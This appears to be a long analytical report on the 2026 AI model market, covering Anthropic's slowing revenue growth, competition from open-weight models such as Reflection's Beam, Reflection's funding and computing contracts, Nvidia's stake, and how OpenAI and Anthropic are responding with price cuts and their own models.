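Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Those contracts explain the higher costs but not the slower growth. Anthropic told investors that it expected its growth rate "to decline over time and to fluctuate from period to period".

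Some slowing was almost inevitable, since another quarter of 144% growth would have meant revenue of $28 billion. But Anthropic also added less revenue in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion).

Lower prices account for a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Growth would have been 52% with that money added back, though customers might have used less at the old prices. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have led Anthropic to lower its prices.

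*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives several other explanations, and open models are not among them. Users disliked three versions of Claude Opus, the 30-day retention rule put customers off Fable, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and businesses may use less AI in the summer. Astra came out on 4 September, so it had less than four weeks to affect the quarter.

The evidence for competition from OpenAI is more direct. OpenAI's growth rose from 17% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third, as Anthropic's fell. Some customers who spent less than Anthropic had hoped may instead have moved work to open models, particularly after Kimi K3 came out in July. The published accounts don't distinguish between the two effects and aren't evidence that open models caused the slowdown.

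### Token share and spending share

In July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of competing models. Three months later, executives and analysts told Olson that open models made up only a small part of enterprise use. Both can be right because OpenRouter counts only its own users' tokens, and those users are not a typical sample of businesses.

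OpenRouter's figures leave out tokens that companies buy directly from OpenAI or through Amazon's Bedrock, as well as employees' use of ChatGPT subscriptions. Developers often use OpenRouter because it makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than the average company. OpenRouter's ranking also changes quickly, and closed models can place high in it. In the week ending 18 August, GPT-5.6 Luna was third and Claude Opus 5 ninth, according to Sacra. OpenRouter cautions that tokens do not translate directly into requests, users or spending.

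Still, open models have uses beyond independent programmers' hobby projects. Cloutier and colleagues point out that Fireworks processed 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. OpenAI's volume had probably grown a lot in those five months, so the comparison is too favourable to Fireworks. But a single host is unlikely to reach 40 trillion tokens a day without large business customers.

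Surveys of large companies have found much less use of open models. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that open models had 11% of enterprise use, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that result. Its survey also predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Beam, so it is a poor guide to late 2026.

Another measure comes from Ramp, which issues payment cards to companies and can see which AI sellers its customers pay. Ramp's data showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This count gives a firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm that spends millions.

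| Measure | Whom it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's token ranking | Developers who use OpenRouter | Direct and cloud customers, subscriptions |
| A host's token count | That host's customers | Everyone else, and the price of the tokens |
| Surveys of large companies | Managers who answer | Small firms, and use that managers don't know about |
| Ramp's customer counts | Companies that pay through Ramp | How much each company uses |
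| Anthropic's accounts | All of Anthropic's paying customers | What those customers spend elsewhere |

None of these measures captures self-hosting well. A bank that runs an open model on rented servers pays for chips, and its token use and bill may not show which model it runs.

Even if everyone counted the same customers, a large share of tokens could be a small share of spending:

open models' spending share = open tokens × open price ÷ total spending

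In a hypothetical case, open models process 60% of tokens at an average of $0.50 per million, and closed models process 40% at $5. For every 100 million tokens, customers spend $30 on open models and $200 on closed ones, so open models receive 13% of spending. At those prices, open models would need to process about 91% of all tokens to receive half of spending.

At an average of 50 cents per million tokens, the 40 trillion tokens Fireworks processes a day would bring in $20 million, or about $1.8 billion a quarter. That is about a seventh of Anthropic's consumption fees. Much of the volume is probably cached text from agents, which costs far less, so actual revenue could be much lower.

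But OpenAI and Anthropic could have lost a lot of revenue even if open models' share of spending is small. In the hypothetical case, if customers would otherwise have bought all 60 million cheap tokens at $5 per million, the closed sellers missed out on $300, more than the $200 they earned. If those customers would have done without AI at that price, the closed sellers lost nothing. The actual loss is presumably in between. Coinbase, which kept its spending flat while its use grew, would probably have bought some but not all of its extra tokens at the higher price.

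### How routing divides the work

A company can split its work among several models by using a router, software that selects a model for each request. This router is unrelated to the small component inside Beam that selects experts for each token.

A simple router follows fixed rules, such as sending invoices to a cheap model and programming to an expensive one. A more flexible router uses a small model to predict whether the cheap model can handle each request. A company can also use a cascade, which sends every request to the cheap model first and passes it to the expensive one only if the answer fails a check.

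For the loan agreements, the bank could ask the cheap model to quote the clause it has found. Ordinary software then searches the agreement for those words. If they aren't there, or if the model reports that the clause is missing, the request goes to a stronger model. The average cost is:

cost per request = cheap model's price + share passed on × strong model's price

If the bank uses Beam at 1.3 cents per check and passes 10% of the agreements on to GPT-6 Astra at 40 cents, the average check costs 5.3 cents, about 87% less than sending every agreement to Astra. The danger is that Beam might quote a real sentence that looks like the required clause but lacks an important condition, and the software would accept the wrong answer.

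The bank could instead use OpenAI's Luna as the cheap model, at an average cost of about 4.9 cents. Routing therefore cuts what OpenAI earns from its most expensive models even if the bank uses no open models.

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and told Axios that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less. That figure is believable at current prices, since Astra costs 31 times as much as hosted Beam for the loan check and about 65 times as much as hosted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for the fifty-step job.

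Large companies seem to want this flexibility. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that in the spring, enterprise leaders said their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model, and technology executives at several Wall Street banks said they were focusing on offering employees more than one. Once a bank has a router and a set of test agreements, trying Beam takes little extra work, and so does returning to OpenAI if its next model is better or cheaper.

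### Testing the forecast that open models will handle 95% of queries

An unnamed AI investor quoted by Axios predicted in July that open models would "eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries" and that the remaining 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. The investor gave no date, and because they are unnamed, readers can't tell whether they own shares in companies that would benefit.

How much closed sellers would lose depends on what customers now pay for that 95%. Suppose a company runs 95 loan checks for every five fifty-step agent jobs, and keeps the agent jobs on Astra, where the five cost about $26. The 95 checks cost $38 if they now run on Astra too, but 84 cents if they run on Luna. Moving all the checks to an open model would cut the company's spending with closed sellers by 60% in the first case and 3% in the second.

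The word "query" is also ambiguous, because an agent that takes fifty steps on one job makes fifty requests. If the investor counts each request as a query, the 5% that stays with closed models would be one such job for every 950 loan checks. The table shows what share of closed sellers' income from such a company would disappear under each way of counting.

| Model now used for the checks | 95 checks and 5 agent jobs | 950 checks and 1 agent job |
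|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 62% |

So the same forecast could mean a trivial loss or the end of the API business. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same input and output prices as Astra and Sol, so the first two rows are a fair guide to Anthropic too.

Sellers of closed models could lose a lot of revenue if most companies still use expensive models for routine work. Axios wrote that most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model, but gave no figures for how much companies spend on that work. The amount probably varies a lot by company. A business that connected everything to Claude Opus two years ago and never changed it has much more spending that could move to open models than one with a careful router, which has already stopped paying high prices for easy requests.

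The forecast is also about shares, and total use is growing quickly. If a company did twenty times as much work with AI, the hardest 5% would be as large as all its AI work today. OpenAI and Anthropic could then keep growing while open models handled nearly all requests.

### Companies that have switched

Rising bills give companies a reason to look for cheaper models. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. That would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, so the second-hand story may be exaggerated. In the same article, Matt Rogers, chief executive of the start-up Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential".

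Augusto Marietti, chief executive of Kong, said in July that the use of open models had surged over the previous quarter because the leading closed models were too expensive. Kong sells software that manages API traffic, so he is in a good position to notice this. He also stands to gain, since companies that use several models have more traffic to manage.

Coding companies are among the clearest examples of the move to open models. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. When a programmer uses Composer, Cursor doesn't have to pay Anthropic or OpenAI for a model to do that work. One decision by a company like Cursor can move the work of many programmers, so companies that sell closed models can lose a lot of business by losing only a few such customers.

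Companies rarely publish how much they save by switching to open models. Coinbase's flat spending is one of the few results with any financial detail, but outsiders can't calculate the saving without knowing how much its use grew. Price comparisons give a rough idea of what other companies might save. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a comparison of text answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Actual savings depend on how often each model fails at the customer's own work.

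Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, also left Anthropic after Anthropic introduced Claude for Legal, a competing product. It moved much of its spending to OpenAI's closed models, although open models should do contract review well and would have freed Spellbook from depending on a seller that might become a competitor.

The best evidence of customers returning to a seller they had left also involves the two closed-model companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in enterprise revenue by the spring. OpenAI then doubled its business revenue in the third quarter, and some of that growth may have come from companies that had earlier moved work to Claude. According to Sacra, companies often use both and shift work between them as new models come out.

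### What keeps customers with closed models

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that Anthropic's best protection is Claude Code, its programming agent. Companies have connected it to their regulatory compliance procedures and to the systems that automatically test and release their software. A company that replaces Claude with Beam has to rebuild and test those connections, however similar the models are. PitchBook adds that open-weight models lack the support that helps keep customers who spend more than $1 million.

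PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54%. Menlo's December 2025 survey gave Anthropic the same share of the coding market, so PitchBook's figure may come from Menlo, an investor in Anthropic. Either way, the figure describes the market at one moment, and customers can still leave when the saving is large enough.

People may also prefer a closed product even when an open model gets better test scores. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic had built around it and partly because test scores are an imperfect guide to real work. Beam scores lower than Kimi K3, so Reflection is at an even greater disadvantage.

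At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Most of its future income therefore depends on customers choosing to keep buying.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending nine times as much. But retention can be this high even if some customers left. If ten customers each spent $1 million, then two left and the other eight increased their spending to $11.25 million each, retention would still be 900%.

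### Beam's use since 16 October

Public information about businesses' use of Beam is scarce. By early December, its weights had been out for only about seven weeks, too little time for many large companies to test a model and move their work to it.

Reflection's agreements with Shinsegae and the US Departments of Energy and War may bring Beam many users later, but none is a case of a customer that stopped paying for GPT or Claude because of Beam.

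Download counts would not show how much spending has moved either. One company may download the same weights fifty times as it sets up new servers, and a researcher may download them and never use them, while a host needs only one copy to serve thousands of customers. Hosted tokens would be a better measure if they excluded the free trial, because many people will try a free model without intending to pay for it.

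Even an accurate figure for spending on Beam wouldn't show how much revenue OpenAI had lost to it, because that depends on which models customers used before. At the prices used earlier, loan checks that cost $1 million on hosted Beam would cost about $6 million on GPT-6.1 Sol and $31 million on Astra, but only about $700,000 on Luna. OpenAI could therefore lose much more revenue than customers spend on Beam, if those customers came from its expensive models.

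Anthropic was still growing when Beam came out. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at the current rate, rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Beam's weights were available for only two weeks of that period. Fourth-quarter accounts will be the first to cover more than a few days of competition from Beam, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of Muse Spark Open, which Meta released one day earlier.

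## How Reflection can afford to give Beam away

Beam will fall further behind closed models until Reflection replaces it, so OpenAI and Anthropic will face lasting competition only if someone keeps paying for new open models. Reflection pays for its models with investors' money. It has raised about $4.6 billion, signed computing contracts worth up to $7.3 billion and disclosed no revenue.

### Money raised and money committed

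Reflection AI has raised about $4.63 billion, according to Sacra's profile of the company: $130 million in March 2025, $2 billion that October and $2.5 billion in March 2026. The last amount is less certain. Turing Post (2026), an AI newsletter, lists it only as reported, although it notes that Laskin confirmed the $25 billion valuation in April.

The valuation is the price investors put on the whole company before adding $2.5 billion, which bought them about 9% of it. Reflection can't spend the valuation, but a high one lets it raise money by selling a smaller share of the company. If new investors accepted the same share price, the current owners would give up about 8% of the company to raise another $2.5 billion, which would pay SpaceX for nearly 17 months.

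Reflection's largest known expense is its computing contract with SpaceX. Reflection pays $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for Nvidia GB300 chips at the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). That comes to $6.3 billion over 42 months. The second contract, with the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius, is worth more than $1 billion and also runs through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*).

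Reflection's competitors also rent chips from SpaceX, on a larger scale. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips and Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000. If Reflection pays as much per chip as Google, it gets about 18,000 chips. At that rate, the 11 million chip-hours in Beam's two main training stages would have cost about $125 million, less than a month's rent. The contract therefore leaves plenty of computing time for trial runs and for the larger model that Reflection is training now.

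The table shows how long $4.63 billion would last from 1 July 2026, when the SpaceX payments began. The calculation spreads $1 billion for Nebius evenly over 42 months and uses an illustrative figure of $15 million a month for Reflection's roughly 230 employees and other expenses.

| Expenses counted | Cost per month | Months | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $150 million | 31 | January 2029 |
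| SpaceX and Nebius | $174 million | 27 | September 2028 |
| SpaceX, Nebius, staff and other expenses | $189 million | 25 | July 2028 |

These dates are probably too late, because the calculation leaves out everything Reflection spent in its first two years. If that was $500 million, the money would run out about three months earlier. The calculation also leaves out anything that would make the money last longer, such as sales, interest and new investment.

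Either way, Reflection is about $2.7 billion short of the money it needs to pay for both contracts to the end of 2029. But after the first three months, either side can end the larger contract, the SpaceX deal, with 90 days' notice. Leaving would cost Reflection about $450 million in rent during the notice period, far less than the $6.3 billion in the headlines. Reflection could also lose most of its chips if another customer offered SpaceX more for them.

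The larger model looks safe for now, but the models after it are more doubtful. According to FutureSearch, The Information reported that Reflection planned to release the larger model in early 2027, well before any of the dates in the table.

### Earning money from a model that anyone can copy

A company that gives away its model's weights can still sell access to the model, but it has to compete with hosts that paid nothing to train it. By the earlier estimate, a fully used server runs the bank's loan check for about half a cent. If Reflection wanted to recover $125 million in training costs from 12 billion such checks, it would have to add about 1 cent to each. It would then need to charge at least 1.5 cents per check, more than the 1.3 cents Together AI charges.

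Reflection could match Together AI's price and recover its training costs more slowly. But as more hosts compete, the price gets closer to half a cent, leaving less to pay for training. Reflection helped rival hosts by releasing ready-made settings and the small drafter model that speeds Beam up. In late November, its own API was still a free public beta.

Selling more tokens is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. At Together AI's prices and the loan check's mix of input and output, Reflection would have to sell about 9 trillion tokens a day to bring in $150 million a month. That is nearly a quarter of what Fireworks processed in August across many models, and Reflection would still have to pay for the chips to serve those customers. Meta can also charge large hosts for its model, but Reflection can't do the same with Beam because of its Apache 2.0 license.

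Laskin has long planned to make money from products and services built around the model. In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025), he said that open weights make customisation possible but not easy, and that companies need tools to test a model, adapt it and build agents with it. On 24 November 2026 he again named ready-to-use installations, customisation and software as sources of income, according to FutureSearch (2026). One such product is Laser, which finds security weaknesses by attacking a customer's systems with permission. Reflection opened Laser to approved commercial partners in November, so rivals cannot download it as they can Beam.

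Services are harder to copy than weights because Reflection's engineers know how they trained Beam and have unpublished data. But any consultant can fine-tune Beam for a bank. The work also needs many people. If half of Reflection's 230 employees each brought in $1 million a year from customers, the company would take in $115 million a year, while SpaceX alone costs it $1.8 billion. Revenue from software like Laser could grow faster because Reflection can sell the same program many times.

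Government work could bring in larger sums. Besides the Pentagon and Shinsegae agreements, FutureSearch lists a sales channel through the computer maker Dell and an agreement covering 17 Department of Energy national laboratories. Foreign governments also have a reason to want weights of their own. In June, Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off its most powerful models after the Trump administration threatened to block foreign nationals from using them. A government that runs Beam on its own computers can't lose access that way.

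None of these agreements has a published price, however. Turing Post argued in March that government deals are slow and uneven, and that most spending on nationally controlled AI goes first to infrastructure rather than to the companies that make models.

Reflection also needs people to want Beam. Antonoglou explained to Turing Post why even supporters of open models often use closed ones: "People don't use something that's not as powerful. Why would they?" He was arguing for building a better open model, but the same point applies to Beam, which ranked eleventh of twelve on Artificial Analysis's list in late November. That is reason to doubt that Reflection will sell much before its next release.

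### FutureSearch's revenue forecast

FutureSearch's median forecast is $35 million in annualised revenue at the end of 2027. A full year of revenue at that rate would cover one week of payments to SpaceX. At $350 million, the top of FutureSearch's range, a year's revenue would cover only ten weeks.

This is one forecaster's judgement, based on little evidence. FutureSearch found no disclosed revenue and no named paying customer as of 25 November, so it had no past growth to project and had to guess how many of Reflection's unpriced agreements would become paid contracts. The range is very wide, and one large government contract could move Reflection from the bottom to the top. The overview gives the low end as $1 million, while the detailed forecast gives $500,000 and puts the middle half of outcomes between $5 million and $130 million.

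The median is low partly because another company might buy Reflection and stop reporting its revenue separately. The measured revenue could then be zero even if Beam sold well under its new owner. For comparison, FutureSearch cites the French developer Mistral, which also releases open models and reached about $312 million a year in revenue two and a half years after it started. Matching that would be a success for a young company, but it wouldn't pay for Colossus 2.

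Reflection could operate on much less money if it stopped trying to catch the leaders. The main training stages for two models of Beam's size a year would cost roughly $250 million, based on the estimate above. Staff and other expenses would add $180 million, bringing the total to $430 million, still more than the top of FutureSearch's range. On these figures, Reflection will probably need outside money through 2027 even if it scales back this way.

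### Why Nvidia pays for free models

Nvidia has invested $800 million in Reflection and can profit from Beam even if Reflection never does. People use models and chips together, like printers and ink, so when one gets cheaper, they usually buy more of the other. Shopifreaks' *Reflection seeks $2.5B raise at $25B valuation* (2026) described Reflection as central to Nvidia's effort to build a set of open models that run on its chips.

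Suppose a closed seller spends 40 cents of each dollar of revenue on chips to run its model, while a host with many competitors spends 70 cents. If a company moves $1 million of yearly spending from the closed seller to the host and uses the savings for more AI work, spending on chips rises from $400,000 to $700,000. If the company does the same work for less, chip sales may fall. Nvidia's bet depends on customers using more AI when it gets cheaper, as Coinbase did.

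The example leaves out the chips that closed companies buy for training, so it makes the shift look better for Nvidia than it may be. Nvidia also earns money when people use Claude, since Anthropic rents hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips from SpaceX. But Anthropic also runs Claude on chips designed by Google and Amazon. A bank or a small host is less likely to have such alternatives, so a market with thousands of buyers suits Nvidia better than one with a few very large ones.

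Nvidia doesn't need a large increase in chip sales to recover its investment. If it makes a profit of 60 cents on each dollar of chips, $1.3 billion in additional sales would be enough. Reflection's own contracts are worth more than five times that, and part of the money indirectly pays for Nvidia chips. Constantin points out that Nvidia both supplies the chips in the SpaceX deal and is an investor in the customer that rents them. It's hard to say how much of this is new business for Nvidia, because SpaceX was renting out spare capacity and might have bought the same chips without Reflection.

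### The talks between Nvidia and Reflection

On 10 October, five days after Reflection unveiled Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in the company or buy it. Reuters' summary, *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026), included a third possibility, an "acqui-hire", in which Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company. The talks were at an early stage, but the Financial Times' sources thought an agreement was possible within weeks. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's source described a smaller deal for more investment or computing power, with no terms agreed.

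FutureSearch found no reported outcome by 25 November, and there appears to have been no deal by early December. The weeks the Financial Times mentioned have passed, though the talks may be continuing.

More money or chips would let Reflection keep training models without many customers, but $1 billion would cover less than seven months of the SpaceX contract. If Nvidia bought Reflection, the supply of models could become more secure, because Nvidia could treat training as a cost of selling chips. Nvidia agreed in September to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, where developers download Beam. But it already makes Nemotron, and it might decide that it doesn't need both Nemotron and Beam.

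An acqui-hire would leave Beam's users with the most uncertainty, since the people who could build its successor would work for Nvidia. Nvidia made a similar deal, reported at $20 billion, with the chip start-up Groq in December 2025. Groq's chief executive moved to Nvidia, and Groq kept running its cloud business, according to *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* (Riley, 2026). The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured that deal to avoid an antitrust review, which may make a second one less attractive.

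### What happens if the money stops

Reflection's accounts support the argument that free models last only as long as somebody is willing to lose money on them. Closed companies also spend investors' money, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. But Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month from customers, more than four times its SpaceX rent, and Reflection has no comparable revenue. If investors stopped funding it, Reflection would have to give up training large models or start charging for them.

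The weights already released would remain usable. Nobody can revoke Beam's licence, so a bank that has tested Beam on its loan agreements can run the same version for years. An open model is more dependable than a closed one in this respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic retire old models and customers then have to test new ones. A host might drop Beam if few people used it, but the bank could rent a server and run Beam there.

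How long an old model stays competitive depends on the work. On the trend behind Mozilla's estimate, the tasks that closed models can complete become about 4.5 times as long each year. Without a successor, Beam would soon be a poor choice for overnight programming jobs. It could go on checking loan agreements for a bank, because those aren't getting much longer, though OpenAI could win the bank back with a cheaper or more accurate model.

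Other developers, such as Meta, would probably also continue. When Reflection unveiled Beam, the most popular open models on OpenRouter came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Tencent and Nvidia, according to Forlini. Most of these companies have other income. Meta sells advertising, Nvidia sells chips, and Tencent runs games and social networks. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that nearly everyone in the AI economy except OpenAI and Anthropic has a reason to prefer open models, according to Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players*. Several companies already pay for open models, though others with a reason to prefer them may not be willing to.

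If each of five developers had a 50% chance of stopping within two years, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would stop would be only 3%. The real risk is higher, because a fall in AI investment would hit several of them at once. American businesses could also lose much of the supply if Congress restricted Chinese models, as the two House committee chairs want for federal contractors. But in August, according to FutureSearch, the White House exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release, which makes it easier for Meta, Nvidia and Reflection to fill the gap.

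A shortage of money would affect the largest models first, since they cost the most to train. Smaller ones such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B are much cheaper to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore expect competition for short, routine tasks to continue even if Reflection shuts down. Competition for long agent jobs depends on a few companies that can afford to keep training large models and giving them away.

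## How OpenAI and Anthropic respond to open-weight competition

OpenAI and Anthropic were already responding to cheap open models when Beam came out in October 2026. Both had taken public positions on open weights and had lowered prices that summer. Neither Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, nor any other executive at either company appears to have commented publicly on Beam by early December.

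### Cheaper models and lower prices

On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and the price of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20%. It had launched the models only three weeks earlier, whereas such cuts often come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On 21 August, it also lowered the price of Sol, the strongest version, until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

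Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 in September. It dropped the plan in August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's first price cuts, without giving a reason, The Stack reported. Its newer Opus and Haiku models cost less than their predecessors, according to Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)*. The table shows how the changes affect the bank's loan check, with prices per million input and output tokens.

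| Model | Earlier price | Later price | Cost of the loan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 4.4 cents, then 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 11 cents, then 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | 22 cents, then 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 (planned) | $2 / $10 | 12 cents (planned), now 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, then 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20 cents, then 16 |
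| Claude Haiku 4.5, then 5.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 4 cents, then 0.4 |

Haiku 5.5 can run the same check for 0.4 cents, less than a third of what hosted Beam costs, but the bank would still have to test whether Haiku finds missing clauses as reliably. Prompts longer than 100,000 tokens cost five times as much per token, though only the last four requests in the fifty-step agent job are that long.

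These prices weaken the claim that Beam does the work for less. A bank that switches to a cheaper model from the same seller also needs no new contract or security review.

OpenAI credited the July cuts to greater efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol rewrote some of the software that runs OpenAI's models, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, they reduce the cost per token by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.7), far less than the 80% cut. OpenAI also mentioned other savings without quantifying them. It may have had a large margin on Luna before the cut, or accepted a small one afterwards.

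Journalists put more weight on competition. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described the two companies as fighting to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, linked the Sol price cut to competition from both Anthropic and China. The two explanations are compatible, since lower costs make a price cut affordable, but a seller without competitors would have little reason to pass on so much of the saving.

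### How competition hurts a seller that keeps its customers

Cutting prices to keep every customer can reduce a seller's revenue more than losing some customers would. A 30% price cut with no change in volume reduces revenue by 30%, while keeping prices the same and losing 20% of volume reduces it by 20%.

The difference is larger after subtracting running costs, because a seller that loses work no longer pays for the computing that work required. Suppose a seller handles 1,000 loan checks at 10 cents each, and each costs 4 cents to run.

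| | Revenue | Running costs | Left for training, other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| Price 30% lower, same volume | $70 | $40 | $30 |
| Same price, 20% less volume | $80 | $32 | $48 |

In this example, cutting the price makes sense only if the seller would otherwise lose more than half of its volume. That may be why OpenAI cut Luna's price so much more than Sol's. Luna's customers use it for routine work that many open models can do, so they are the most likely to leave. But the cut could also lead customers of OpenAI's expensive models to switch to Luna. A bank that moved its loan checks from Sol to Luna in August would have paid OpenAI about 95% less for them.

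Lower running costs or more use can make up for either loss. After the 30% price cut, the seller gets back to $60 if its running cost falls from 4 cents to 2 and customers buy 20% more checks. If its running cost stays at 4 cents, it has to sell twice as many checks. The seller that held its price gets back to $60 if its remaining customers buy 25% more checks, or if its running cost falls to 2.5 cents.

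Customers would have to buy five times as many Luna tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue as before. That is possible where AI use is growing quickly, but OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's sales. Even if revenue recovers, OpenAI might have earned more without the competition, since use of its models was growing and its costs were falling anyway.

### Products built around the models

OpenAI's July cut let subscribers to ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, do more work for the same fee, because Luna and Terra began to use fewer of the credits included in a paid plan. OpenAI therefore did not lose 80% of its income from subscribers who used Luna. A monthly fee is also harder to compare with a host's price per token.

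A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps track of its work. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on their tests but was not better to use. They credited Anthropic's work on its harness, and called OpenAI's Codex "comparatively crude" at the time. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown by more than $65 billion since the general release of its agent, Claude Code, in May 2025, although that figure includes everything the company sells.

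If a good harness can make up for lower test scores, an open model that matches Claude on tests may still not replace it at work. This weakens the premise that businesses can and will move their work to Beam, but mainly for programming and office work done by agents, because tasks like the loan check hardly need a harness.

OpenAI also encourages customers to divide work among its own models. It suggests that Sol could plan a programming job and Luna could then write and test the code. Companies use the same kind of routing to bring in cheap open models, but here all of the money goes to OpenAI. Customers can also pay twice the standard price for a mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast.

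Selling finished products can also drive API customers away. Spellbook, for example, left Anthropic over Claude for Legal. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep customers who are concerned about their data by offering zero data retention and customer-held logs.

### Releasing stronger models faster

OpenAI and Anthropic have also shortened the time between model releases. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods. Leading closed models came out an average of 213 days apart in the first period, which ended in 2024. The average interval fell to 120 days in the second, when models learned to reason at length, and to 51 days in the current period of agents.

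Open models have also been catching up faster. They took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. However, closed companies now release nearly three new models in 4.8 months, whereas at their old pace they released about two in 8.5 months. So by the time an open model matches a given closed model, more newer closed models are already out. How much this helps the closed companies depends on how much better each new model is.

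Faster releases weaken the case that Beam is good enough, but only for customers whose work benefits from a better model. They can also spread each model's training costs over fewer sales. In the earlier example, training added $1 to the price of a million tokens. If a successor replaces the model after half the expected sales, training adds $2, at a time when competition is pushing prices down.

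### OpenAI's own open-weight models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2. The larger one runs on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on a laptop. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described the release as partly a response to Chinese competition. Altman had said in January, after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models.

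According to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its new open-weight models only from publicly known components, so competitors would learn nothing about how its best models worked. OpenAI also declined to publish comparisons with Chinese open models. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the models "complementary" to the products it sells.

The strategy had changed little by July 2026, when Scientific American wrote that OpenAI and Google offered families of open-weight models but kept their most capable systems closed. The article did not list Anthropic among the companies with open models.

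OpenAI's open models give customers who insist on American weights an alternative to Beam, and a company that starts with gpt-oss may later buy a stronger model from OpenAI. But if OpenAI released an open model as good as Luna, hosts could sell the same work without paying OpenAI. It can therefore compete more easily by releasing weak open models than strong ones. Each release also adds to the supply of open models, which the argument that Beam is a threat depends on.

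### The policy dispute of July 2026

In July, some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on businesses' use of Chinese open models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies joined Nvidia in signing its letter supporting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

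In a reply published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought it was irrelevant whether such a government also published the weights.

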